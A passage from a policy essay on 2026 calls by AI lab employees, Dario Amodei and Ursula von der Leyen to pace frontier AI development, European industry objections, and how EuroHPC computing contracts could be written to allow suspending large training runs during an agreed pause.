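On 28 July 2026, two days before EuroHPC opened its tender, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary. OpenAI endorsed the effort, writing that the world will at some point "need to pace the rate of AI advancement", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

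Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, urging the industry to slow down now so that safety work could catch up. He asked for outside evaluators and an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he proposed had become law in Europe in August 2025.

Four days later, von der Leyen backed the idea in her State of the Union address. She promised to bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace the development of frontier models (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*, 2026). She also pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada and the United Kingdom (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions, and sceptics noted that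 most leading developers are outside Europe (Euronews, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026).

European companies were more hostile. Mistral and others accused their American rivals of using safety concerns to entrench their dominance, as Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen report in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (2026). This partly supports the fear of another competitor, since the company best placed to become Europe's frontier developer opposes slowing down. But some of the European criticism concerned who should make the rules. According to Xinhua, Kristian Kersting, an AI professor in Darmstadt, objected that letting a few companies define dangerous AI and choose their own inspectors is not real regulation. That is also an argument for giving public authorities the computing power and expertise to judge for themselves.

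The American developers have found it hard to slow down too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although he had recommended 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*).

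The gigafactory plan does not directly contradict these proposals. A waiting period applies to companies that already have a frontier model and want to use it for AI research. A hospital running an open model in Spain does not affect how fast frontier AI advances. The two policies would conflict if EuroHPC held its competition for open frontier models while von der Leyen was asking other developers to wait. Developers who had not agreed to any waiting period could also use a published frontier model immediately.

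The operator of a computing site could help enforce a limit on large training runs, but it would struggle to enforce Amodei's waiting period. It can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not whether the AI agents running on them are designing a drug or the next AI model. Checking that would require developers to open their internal records to outside inspectors, as Anthropic has begun to do with METR.

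The EU could still use the contracts it is about to sign to prepare for a slowdown. They could allow it to suspend large training runs on publicly funded computing time during an agreed pause and require it to compensate the operator. In the first phase, about €48 million a year of EU and national purchases at a large site would go to development work. Sixty days of idle time would therefore cost at most €8 million, and less if the operator could rent the chips to someone else.
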